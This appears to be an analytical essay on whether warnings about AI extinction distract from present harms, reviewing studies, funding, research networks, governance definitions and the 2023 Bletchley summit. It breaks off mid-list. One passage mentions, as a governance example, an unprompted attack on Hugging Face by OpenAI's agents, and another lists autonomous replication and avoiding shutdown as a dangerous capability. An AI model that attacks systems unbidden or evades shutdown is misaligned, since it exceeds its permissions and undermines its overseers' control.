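All three depend on what would have happened without the warnings, which is hard to observe. In the summer of 2023, most critics simply asserted that the warnings distracted people, but Blake Richards and three co-authors, writing in Noema, described a mechanism: people and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but attention to extinction could come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI. A warning about one danger of a technology might also make people more alert to its other dangers.

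### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi used real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment,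 they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

Reading warnings about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If the warnings also distracted participants from immediate harms, they should have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows how these participants' ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

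| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | not used | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A few of that many tests will look positive by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After this adjustment, only the 0.18 rise in the table is statistically significant, and distraction would have produced a fall.

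Only the 0.42-point fall in May supports the critics. The fall is not trivial, and it narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. June showed a rise of 0.11 points, with an implied margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall as large as May's is unlikely.

In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps some participants did not take the "if it happened" part of the question literally.

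The experiments have limits. Distraction is partly about priorities, but participants could give both kinds of risk a ten, so the ratings did not force them to choose. They also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. And they came from an online survey panel, while foundation officers, ministers and legislators decide on grants and laws. A foundation officer could be as worried as ever about biased hiring software and still move a grant to something else, so the experiments don't measure effects on budgets.

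*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a broader conclusion, citing the experiments as proof that the common claim about distraction is false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling message from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The study didn't test whether one message weakens another, but it suggests that when present harms and extinction compete for the public's attention, present harms usually get more of it.

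Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction from AI seriously and want the public to demand policies against it. They advise people who share this aim to talk about jobs and children instead, because three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure of concern, but these figures suggest the warnings never held much public attention.

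So there is little support for the claim that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. Repeated exposure over several years might have a different effect, but the critics would need to show that it does.

### Money and policy

Many critics worried more about distracting people with power than about distracting the public. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Researchers can't randomly assign warnings to foundations and parliaments, so the evidence is what these institutions did after the spring of 2023.

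The grants that are easiest to compare increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR, which had published the accusation of distraction in March 2023, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on work on AI's present harms, though they did not specify a period.

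Governments also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set rules for developers of the largest models, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Between June and November that year, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and elections, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one. The critics' best evidence is probably the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. Some people objected to that choice at the time.

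Measures of attention are mixed but mostly favourable to the ethics side. Well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings than before. After controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in Google search interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear link. The calculation also assumes that no other event drove several of these searches at once, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for a year as eventful as 2023.

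Environmental policy offers an inconclusive comparison. People in richer countries breathe less polluted air than they did a decade ago, even though climate change has dominated environmental debate. But the air might have improved faster if the debate had focused less on climate change.

The AI indicators also can't rule out slower growth in support for work on present harms, though they make a collapse very unlikely, at least up to the end of 2023. ChatGPT had brought money and attention to almost everything connected with AI, so grants for ethics work could have risen and still been smaller than they would have been without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of those announced in August may have been in preparation before the extinction statement.

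People who argue about distraction may also mean different things by "losing money". Suppose funding rises from $10 million to $20 million for ethics research and from $10 million to $60 million for safety research. Ethics researchers can do twice as much work, but their share of the combined funding falls from a half to a quarter. Someone who wants more audits of hiring software would call this progress, while someone who worries about which experts ministers listen to could reasonably call it a loss.

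The two fields also don't get all their money from the same donors. Roytburg and Miller describe separate funding streams. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, not to research on welfare algorithms. Similarly, GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025, but that doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone.

More recent evidence comes mainly from researchers' own accounts. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at a 2026 conference meant for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee, who reviews grant applications, saw encouraging signs that funders were starting to support more research on AI's effects on people and institutions.

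Bo and colleagues' survey provides some evidence that safety research has not severely reduced funding for ethics research. Respondents rated, from 0 to 4, how much a lack of funding had held back their research with human participants. Technical researchers averaged 2.1 and researchers who study AI's social effects averaged 2.2. If safety research had taken most of the money, one might expect a bigger gap. But the question was only about research with human participants, which is expensive in any field. One interviewee had to abandon such a study because it would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Many present harms are hard to study without human participants, so an equal division of money would still pay for fewer studies of them.

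Roytburg and Miller argue that official policy documents now reproduce the split between the fields. They say that a major international report on AI safety largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not cover long-term catastrophes. But leaving bias out of one document does no harm if another institution with real power deals with it. To support their claim about policy, the critics need evidence that a government dropped or weakened a particular measure because its officials were focused on the risk of human extinction.

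The claim about money and policy therefore remains open. Support for work on present harms did not visibly fall in 2023. It may still have been a smaller share of the total, or less than it would have been without the warnings about future AI, but nobody has properly measured either.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's study of 6,442 papers gives the most detailed picture of the divide between safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept the papers that matched at least one term, and used a language model to remove those mainly about something else.

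Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched from either list. A score of 1 means the paper matched only safety terms, 0 means it matched only ethics terms, and anything in between means it matched both. They scored each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. For the network of authors, they left out anyone with only one paper and linked any two people who had co-written a paper.

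The study's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1 percent overall. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher. The corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent.

An example shows how these three figures fit together. Suppose there are 1,000 links between safety researchers, and these are 73.5 percent of all links involving safety researchers. Then about 361 links connect safety researchers to ethics researchers. If those are the remaining 31.8 percent of links involving ethics researchers, about 773 links are within ethics. In total, about 1,773 of 2,134 links, or 83.1 percent, are within a community.

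The calculation requires every author it includes to be classified as either safety or ethics, but 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors' links out of the 83.1 percent or assigned each mixed author to one side. Either way, the figure obscures the people who do the most to connect the two fields.

The right comparison for 83.1 percent is about 51 percent, the share of links in the example above that would stay within one community if people chose their co-authors at random. The gap is large, but some of it comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller label people by their papers, so two people who have written all their papers together always get the same label. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition would probably look divided on this measure too, although nobody claims the two fields are hostile to each other.

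To check that their results were not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of artificial one, called null models. In the label-shuffle model, they kept all the links but dealt out the safety and ethics labels at random. In the rewiring model, they kept each person's number of links but randomised who was at the other end. Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in both. (Neither model corrects for the shared papers, because both break the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote together.)

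The same comparison makes Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding less striking. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and counted how many pass through the best-connected people.

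| Share of shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1 percent of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5 percent of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When labels are assigned at random, the top 5 percent of authors still account for 86.4 percent of the chains. So nearly all of this concentration comes from how research networks normally look, with a few prolific people who have written with many others. We can learn very little from it about safety and ethics in particular.

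The distance between researchers is better evidence of a real gap. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0 percent. Ethics research is evidently rather scattered, which may explain some of the distance between the fields.

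The labels also limit the study's relevance to the distraction claim. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "jailbreaking" (getting a chatbot to ignore its rules), "explainability", "testing" and "human feedback", so a paper on how to stop today's chatbots from writing abuse would count as safety research. The study therefore compares two communities that both do a lot of work on current AI, rather than research on present harms with research on future systems. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the distraction argument, and suggest only that it helps to explain the divide.

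### Refusal or ordinary specialisation?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field, which is a more direct way to find hostility. (Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement in 2023.) They distinguish four ways in which a researcher can respond to the tension between safety and ethics:

- **Radical confrontation:** trying to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** refusing to engage with the substance of the disagreement.
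- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** working alongside the other field and acknowledging it, but without dealing with what divides the two.
- **Critical bridging:** setting out real disagreements while looking for problems to work on together.

To sort the papers, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They counted 1 and 2 as low, and 3 and 4 as high. They could not get the full text of 19 of the 3,555 papers, which leaves the following:

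| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

The small categories are somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, but the two sets of scores were then no longer fully independent.

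A bigger problem with the 95.4 percent in the disengagement category is that the scoring doesn't match the definition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper needs only two low scores to count as disengaged, and it gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. That was true of 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers. Not mentioning the other field is evidence of refusal only if the author had a reason to mention it.

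Most of the 95.4 percent is probably ordinary specialisation. About a fifth of the disengaged papers propose ways to make AI systems robust, for example against inputs designed to fool them, and none of the bridging or confrontation papers do.

In other cases, ignoring the other field's work is a real omission. One paper in the study warns that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. A safety researcher who builds a toxicity filter without considering this has left out part of the work. A fairer measure of refusal would be the share of papers that ignore the other field, counting only papers on problems where that field has something relevant to contribute.

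Open hostility is rare, with only 26 ethics papers (about 1.5 percent) and six safety papers in the study's confrontation category. Some of the ethics papers make the distraction argument, that a focus on future threats obscures existing harms. Others argue that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Researchers evidently argue about this much more in newspapers and on social media, which the study does not cover, than in their papers.

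Bo and colleagues conclude from their interviews that the barrier between the fields is a lack of access to knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters. One interviewee described difficulty finding experts on the human side of AI. In the survey, researchers from different disciplines mostly agreed about how serious four risks were, and on average they rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their respondents were probably more open to cooperation than most researchers.

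Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found many problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study. Both groups want to explain how AI systems reach their decisions. Ethics researchers often want explanations that people can act on after a system makes a decision about them, while safety researchers want explanations that help them monitor and control what a model does. Both groups also worry about misuse, weak governance and poor information about training data.

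Among the 163 papers outside the disengagement category, the most common shared theme is whether tests of AI support the conclusions people draw from them. About three-quarters of the papers from each field raise it. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. These criticisms are much the same, and a joint standard for good tests would help with both present and future systems.

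The two fields give other shared problems very little joint attention. Only six papers deal with the safety of many AI systems acting together, where agents that share components could all fail in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that both fields neglect questions like this. If so, separation does harm even when neither field takes anything from the other.

### Separation is not displacement

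Both studies show that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, though the headline figures make this separation seem more unusual or hostile than it is. Neither study shows that safety research has displaced research on present harms, since two fields can both grow without any contact between them.

Displacement could make the fields look less separate. For example, an ethics researcher who has spent years studying biased hiring software might join a safety group to work on future systems. She would then have co-authors in both fields and count as a mixed author. If many people did the same, research on hiring software would lose staff while links between the fields multiplied, and researchers studying the network might interpret those links as a good sign.

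The claim that research on future AI takes talent from work on present harms is still worth testing, because most people can pursue only one research career at a time. Whether it does depends on what safety researchers would otherwise have done. Some might have studied fairness, while others might have built advertising systems or gone into another branch of computer science. Testing this would require following people's career choices over several years. A study could compare students who received a safety fellowship with similar applicants who narrowly missed one, and count how many in the second group went on to study present harms.

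## A 2023 review that bounds the field by usefulness

Whereas Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by their vocabulary, Matthijs Maas, who studies technology law and global governance, sorted research by what it could contribute. In 2023 he wrote two surveys for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. *Advanced AI Governance* organises the field's research by topic, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects the terms people use for the AI they want to govern.

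### The definition and the four criteria

Maas defines advanced AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect "existing and future AI systems". Its purpose is to help the world choose what role advanced AI will have, and then get through the transition. Advanced AI appears only in this purpose, so researchers can study systems as ordinary as a hiring algorithm. Dafoe's 2018 definition instead made advanced AI the thing to govern.

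The word "choose" also allows more options than Dafoe's "beneficial development and use", since the world could choose to give advanced AI a small role, or to wait.

Maas included a piece of research in his review if it met any one of four criteria:

- It is explicitly about governing future, potentially transformative AI.
- It is about governing today's AI, and at least some of its authors care what it implies for future systems.
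- It is about today's AI and its authors probably had no such interest, but people who work on advanced AI governance do or could draw lessons from it.
- It is about something other than AI, such as an older technology, and offers lessons of the same kind.

Maas says he does not want to police the field's boundaries. He generally counts research as part of the field if it "helps answer a part of the advanced AI governance puzzle", whatever its authors' politics or vocabulary.

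### Four papers and what the test excludes

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concerns a possible treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Signatories would need to know that rivals weren't secretly improving their algorithms. Scher considers more than 20 ways to check, from international search warrants to automated reviews of training code. The paper easily meets the first criterion.

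A comparison of current rules for general-purpose AI, such as the 2026 study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, meets the second or third criterion. Readers often can't tell which, because it depends on what the authors care about, but a useful paper belongs to the field either way. Maas lists the EU's AI Act because he expects today's rules to affect how companies develop advanced AI and to limit the room for new proposals.

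An audit that compares a face-recognition system's error rates for different groups meets the third criterion. Maas's review covers model cards, in which developers report how well a model works under different conditions and for different groups, and an audit could supply figures for them. He also mentions pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen and led to dangerous outcomes for darker-skinned patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. He uses them to show that engineers can't make a device safe by attending only to the technology.

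The fourth paper, a history of nuclear arms control, meets the fourth criterion. Maas cites research on how states monitored compliance with test bans and limits on arsenals, and on the Baruch Plan, a failed proposal to put nuclear weapons under world control.

All four papers pass, and it is hard to think of one that wouldn't. Maas's entries include the treasure fleets of Ming-dynasty China, the 366 days it took to build Disneyland, the decline of duelling after pistols replaced swords, and a *Mission: Impossible* film that deepened President Biden's concerns about AI. A purely technical paper on a cheaper way to train models would also count, as evidence of how fast algorithms improve. Maas mostly left out unpublished work, and he estimates that he captured at most about 70 percent of the research on many topics. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody can count all the research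 from which someone could draw a lesson.

Maas was stricter in choosing terms than in choosing papers. His survey of terms mostly omits names for desirable kinds of AI, such as "responsible AI", "explainable AI" and "trustworthy AI", because only some of them were coined with especially advanced systems in mind. These names make up a good part of the vocabulary of AI ethics, and Maas says adding them later would be valuable.

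Under the third and fourth criteria, people who work on advanced AI governance judge what is useful. The face-recognition audit counts for what it can teach them, not for its value to someone the police wrongly arrested. This is harmless in a reading list, especially as Maas says that including a work doesn't mean endorsing it. If a foundation used the same test to award grants, it might fund an audit whose method would work on more advanced systems and reject one that would only help the people misidentified today. AI Now could apply the test in reverse and ask whether research on superintelligence helps to govern the AI already in use. Scher's paper would do rather well on that test, since the whistleblower protections he favours would also help employees who report a biased hiring tool.

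Judgements of usefulness also depend on forecasts. The history of nuclear inspections is most instructive if building advanced AI takes enormous facilities that inspectors can find. If a small team could build it after a theoretical breakthrough, the history of computer viruses might be a better guide. Researchers with different forecasts would therefore find different work useful. Maas avoids this problem by not choosing between forecasts. He quotes Dafoe's call for a field open to different motivations, and he presents his final list of policy proposals "without comparison or prioritization". This is reasonable for a review, but it gives researchers no way to decide which of the many topics that might be relevant to study first.

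### Sixty-nine terms in four families

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The appendix contains more than 20 definitions of AGI alone. He sorted the terms into four families by whether they describe the AI's form, a possible path to developing it, its effect on society, or a critical capability, usually a dangerous one.

| Family | Example | Strength | Weakness | Policy it suggests |
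|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | AGI | Widely known, and a stated goal of leading laboratories | Hard to measure | A public decision on whether anyone should build it |
| Path of development | Prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without new ideas about how intelligence works | Close to what laboratories actually do | Misleading if progress takes another path | Controls on computing power |
| Effect on society | Transformative AI | Allows comparison with steam power or electricity | Often clear only afterwards | Responses to the effects, such as support for displaced workers |
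| Dangerous capability | Autonomous replication, meaning a model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | Identifies what people actually fear | Nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance | Tests for that ability before release |

The same term can belong to more than one family. AGI is a term about form if it means AI that can do the full range of human tasks, but it is a term about effects on society under OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work. Dafoe's "advanced AI" belongs with the terms about dangerous capabilities, because he described it in a footnote as "more capable (and dangerous)".

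Maas thinks that even people who doubt AGI will ever arrive have reason to use the term, because laboratories say they are trying to build it and the public ought to be able to ask whether they should. AI Now objects that talk of AGI shuts down debate. Both can be right, since a legislator may use the term to question a laboratory while an executive uses it to put off regulation.

One weakness of terms that define AI by its form is that people may always expect "real AGI" soon and never recognize it in a system they already use. Maas therefore suggests "general-purpose AI system" or "foundation model" (a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks). These terms are practical for policy because they cover systems that exist today and set no upper limit on what those systems can do. But they don't separate current from advanced AI, so anyone who wants to study only future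 systems needs a different term.

Policy depends most on which path leads to advanced AI, and Maas counts at least 11 proposed paths. If the path is scaling up existing methods, computing power is the obvious thing to control. Merging human brains with computers would raise questions of consent, privacy and employers monitoring workers' brains. A theoretical breakthrough might let a small team succeed with so little computing power that controls on chips would miss it. By 2023 most of the evidence favoured scaling, but a law built around one path would still need revision if researchers found a better one.

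Terms about dangerous capabilities can apply to an AI system whether or not it is general. A tool that only designs biological molecules, for example, might help someone make a weapon. Besides weapons and hacking, this family of terms covers conscious machines that could suffer, AI judges, and technology that would let a small group rule indefinitely. Maas considers the family the most promising for regulation, though he thinks many of its terms need much sharper definitions first.

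### Definitions for building, studying and regulating

Maas distinguishes three purposes for a definition. AI developers want one that helps them agree on what they are trying to build and what counts as progress, so they tend to prefer terms about form or path. Social scientists and historians want to understand what AI does to the world, so terms about effects and capabilities are more useful to them. Lawmakers need to specify who must obey a rule, and Maas thinks terms about effects or capabilities are usually better for them too.

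Definitions can influence policy before anyone drafts a law. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it to human performance. They suggest that the human comparison may direct policymakers' attention towards future threats. Murdick and colleagues found that the definition of AI research affects which measures analysts use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead.

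A definition that works well for research can fail in law. If a government required a licence for "transformative AI", a company would have to know before release whether its model qualified, while a historian can wait for the model's effects to appear. Maas draws on the legal researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that a good legal definition covers neither too much nor too little, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. "Transformative AI" is flexible and fairly easy to understand, but an official couldn't apply it to a new model.

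Legal interpretation is another difficulty, because courts in many countries give words their ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meanings of "transformative" and "frontier" differ from the ones researchers use. Even a term that everyone understands can stop matching what lawmakers meant to control as the technology changes, a failure that Maas calls governance misspecification.

Conversely, one definition of "high-risk" AI in the EU's AI Act covers safety components of products that already need an independent assessment under EU law. A manufacturer can look up whether its product needs one, but a researcher learns almost nothing from the definition about what the system can do. Researchers and regulators may need different terms, in which case someone has to check from time to time that the terms still refer to roughly the same systems.

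### Technical AI governance: a boundary around tools

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", a definition that doesn't depend on the kind of AI. "Technical" here refers to fields such as engineering, mathematics and computer science. The paper, revised in 2025, has 33 authors, including GovAI's director and Hugging Face staff.

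They see three uses for this work: to identify problems that need a policy, to inform the choice between policies, and to make a chosen policy enforceable. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. Policymakers became enthusiastic about watermarks before anyone knew whether they could survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Text watermarks are especially doubtful because someone can reword the text.

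The paper arranges its problems in a grid. One axis lists four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists activities, such as assessing a target, gaining access to it, verifying claims about it or securing it. Two further activities, translating policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the whole industry, apply to all four targets.

One problem in the grid, how to remove illegal or harmful images from a training dataset, concerns a harm that exists now. Some datasets consist of web addresses, so if the owner deletes the bad ones, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where to find the images. Another problem is how to tell whether a cluster of chips is training a large model without reading the customer's data. A solution would matter a great deal to governments trying to enforce a halt to superintelligence development.

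Unlike Maas's criteria, this boundary clearly excludes some research. Reuel and colleagues leave out technical work that directly makes AI safer, more capable or more ethical. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is out of scope, while a method that lets an outside auditor check whether it refuses is in scope. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. For example, the grid includes work on models that resist attempts to remove their safeguards, which makes them safer as well as easier to govern. Reuel and colleagues decide borderline cases by asking whether the work supports governance, so here they too rely on usefulness. But they consider usefulness for governing any AI, which doesn't require a forecast.

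The table compares how the four papers fare under each approach.

| Paper | Maas's criteria | Technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance with a halt to superintelligence | In | Mostly in |
| Comparing rules for general-purpose AI | In | Out |
| Auditing face recognition | In | In |
| History of nuclear arms control | In | Out |

Technical AI governance includes one paper about advanced AI and one about current AI. It excludes the legal and historical papers, which anyone drafting a treaty would also want to read.

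The boundary could also encourage people to look for technical solutions to political problems, as Reuel and colleagues warn. The people affected by Robodebt's averaging, for example, needed an official who would listen to them. Discovering that the averaging was wrong didn't require a new evaluation method.

Better tools could still fill important gaps in what outsiders know. Bucknall cites a Stanford index of how much developers disclose, on which they averaged 89 percent for information about their models' capabilities and 15 percent for information about the models' effects. Developers may disclose little about effects partly because they don't know them either. It is even harder to base a law on a term such as "transformative AI" when the companies best placed to report the effects disclose so little about them.

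### How others have drawn the boundary since

The tool-based boundary has lasted. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei describe a 2026 meeting at a major machine-learning conference for work on "evaluations, safeguards, and access controls". They don't mention how advanced the AI must be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, had six papers there, including Scher's. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one team built a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, progress on a problem that Reuel and colleagues had listed as open. Scher's easiest recommendation, whistleblower protection, needs no technical research, so the organisers evidently didn't apply the boundary very strictly.

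Other writers limit the field by the level at which people make rules. The *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers efforts to shape AI through cooperation and regulation across borders. Like Tallberg and colleagues, its editors define AI broadly.

Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, is still about increasingly powerful AI, but he now asks what kind of problem a regulator faces. Rayón-Viña (2026) explains in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* that Maas wants governments to regulate the changes AI makes possible in society, not the technology itself. Maas distinguishes six kinds of problem, which he had already listed in the 2023 review: ethical challenges, security threats, safety risks, structural changes, shared benefits that require cooperation, and disruption of the law itself.

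The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how the same AI system could cause safety, security and structural problems. Nobody had told the agents to attack, so it was a safety problem, and the remedies include better testing and containment. If a criminal had directed them, it would have been a security threat and a matter for the police. If such attacks became so common that only the largest companies could defend themselves, the problem would be a structural change in the economy, and competition law might matter more than testing, containment or policing.

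Maas is still willing to learn from distant cases. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he mentions a footnote on an early example of export controls, in which medieval empires stopped China from buying good warhorses. He also advises people not to read the book if they think nothing from before 2022 could help regulate modern AI.

Classifying problems this way still requires forecasts, because a government has to foresee a structural change to prevent it. It also takes a lot of expertise, and Rayón-Viña objects that many public administrations lack the specialist staff and the coordination between departments that Maas's approach requires. He adds that Maas doesn't explain in detail who would build or pay for this capacity. A regulator with few AI specialists may prefer a cruder definition that it can apply.

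## How a summit, an institute and an expert report set their scope

In November 2023, the British government invited about 100 participants to Bletchley Park for a two-day summit on AI safety. The summit couldn't cover as much as Maas's review, so the government had to choose which AI and which dangers the participants would discuss. It also used the summit to launch an institute and commission an expert report. The people who ran the institute and the report had to make the same choice about scope, and have since changed what they cover.

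### Two risks for a two-day summit

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Four AI companies had launched an industry body that July with a very similar definition, but theirs required a frontier model to exceed the best existing ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called the term a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. That is a fair objection to the companies' definition, which no existing model could meet. By adding "match", the government covered the best models of 2023, but not the older and simpler software that most public agencies used.

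The government also made room for some narrow AI, because it couldn't know how general the riskiest systems of the future would be.

The summit's definition of AI safety was much broader than its agenda. Safety meant preventing and reducing physical, psychological and economic harms from AI, whether they affected one person or the whole world. This would include the harm done by a hiring algorithm that wrongly rejects applicants. But the summit concentrated on misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, and to each country's own policies. It said it wanted to avoid duplicating work already under way and did not want to minimise these risks.

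This reasoning holds only if the other forums deal with the issues left to them. One of them, the Council of Europe, did produce a substantial treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024 and which Britain signed. Much of the other international work consisted of voluntary principles.

The summit's agenda was also narrower than the discussion paper that the UK government published for it. The paper covered social harms as well as misuse and loss of control, although it did not represent government policy.

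### The letter and the declaration

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, campaigners and academics objected in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers among the signatories. (Cantwell-Corn worked for Connected by Data, one of the three groups that organised the letter.)

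The signatories objected to the agenda because they thought it dwelt on remote "existential risks" when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or facing unfair loan checks based on their postcode. They also objected to the guest list, complaining that the companies that built frontier systems had a say in the rules while the workers and communities most affected had very little. A different agenda would not have solved the second problem, because the same companies could have dominated a discussion of hiring software.

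The letter argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued in 2019. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, another organiser, pointed out that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias. This was awkward for the government because it had left bias partly to domestic policy, which meant trusting it to police its own departments.

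At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which restored many of the missing subjects. They acknowledged that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, privacy and reducing bias among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them critically important and urgent.

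However, they made firmer plans for frontier AI, which was the subject of almost all the tasks in the declaration. They welcomed the efforts of existing forums to address risks in daily life, but on frontier AI they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, build a shared scientific understanding, develop policies based on it, support a research network and meet again in 2024.

In the chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. This is weak evidence that these were the right priorities, since the government had chosen the participants for a meeting about frontier AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the summit as bringing long-term risks to the forefront. That description fits loss of control better than misuse, because criminals could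 already use existing AI in cyberattacks.

### The institute's first, wider scope

The summit's organisers had set bias aside, but the new AI Safety Institute took it up. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to study both the most advanced current systems and future developments, so it did not have to choose between them.

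The government listed four areas for its first tests:

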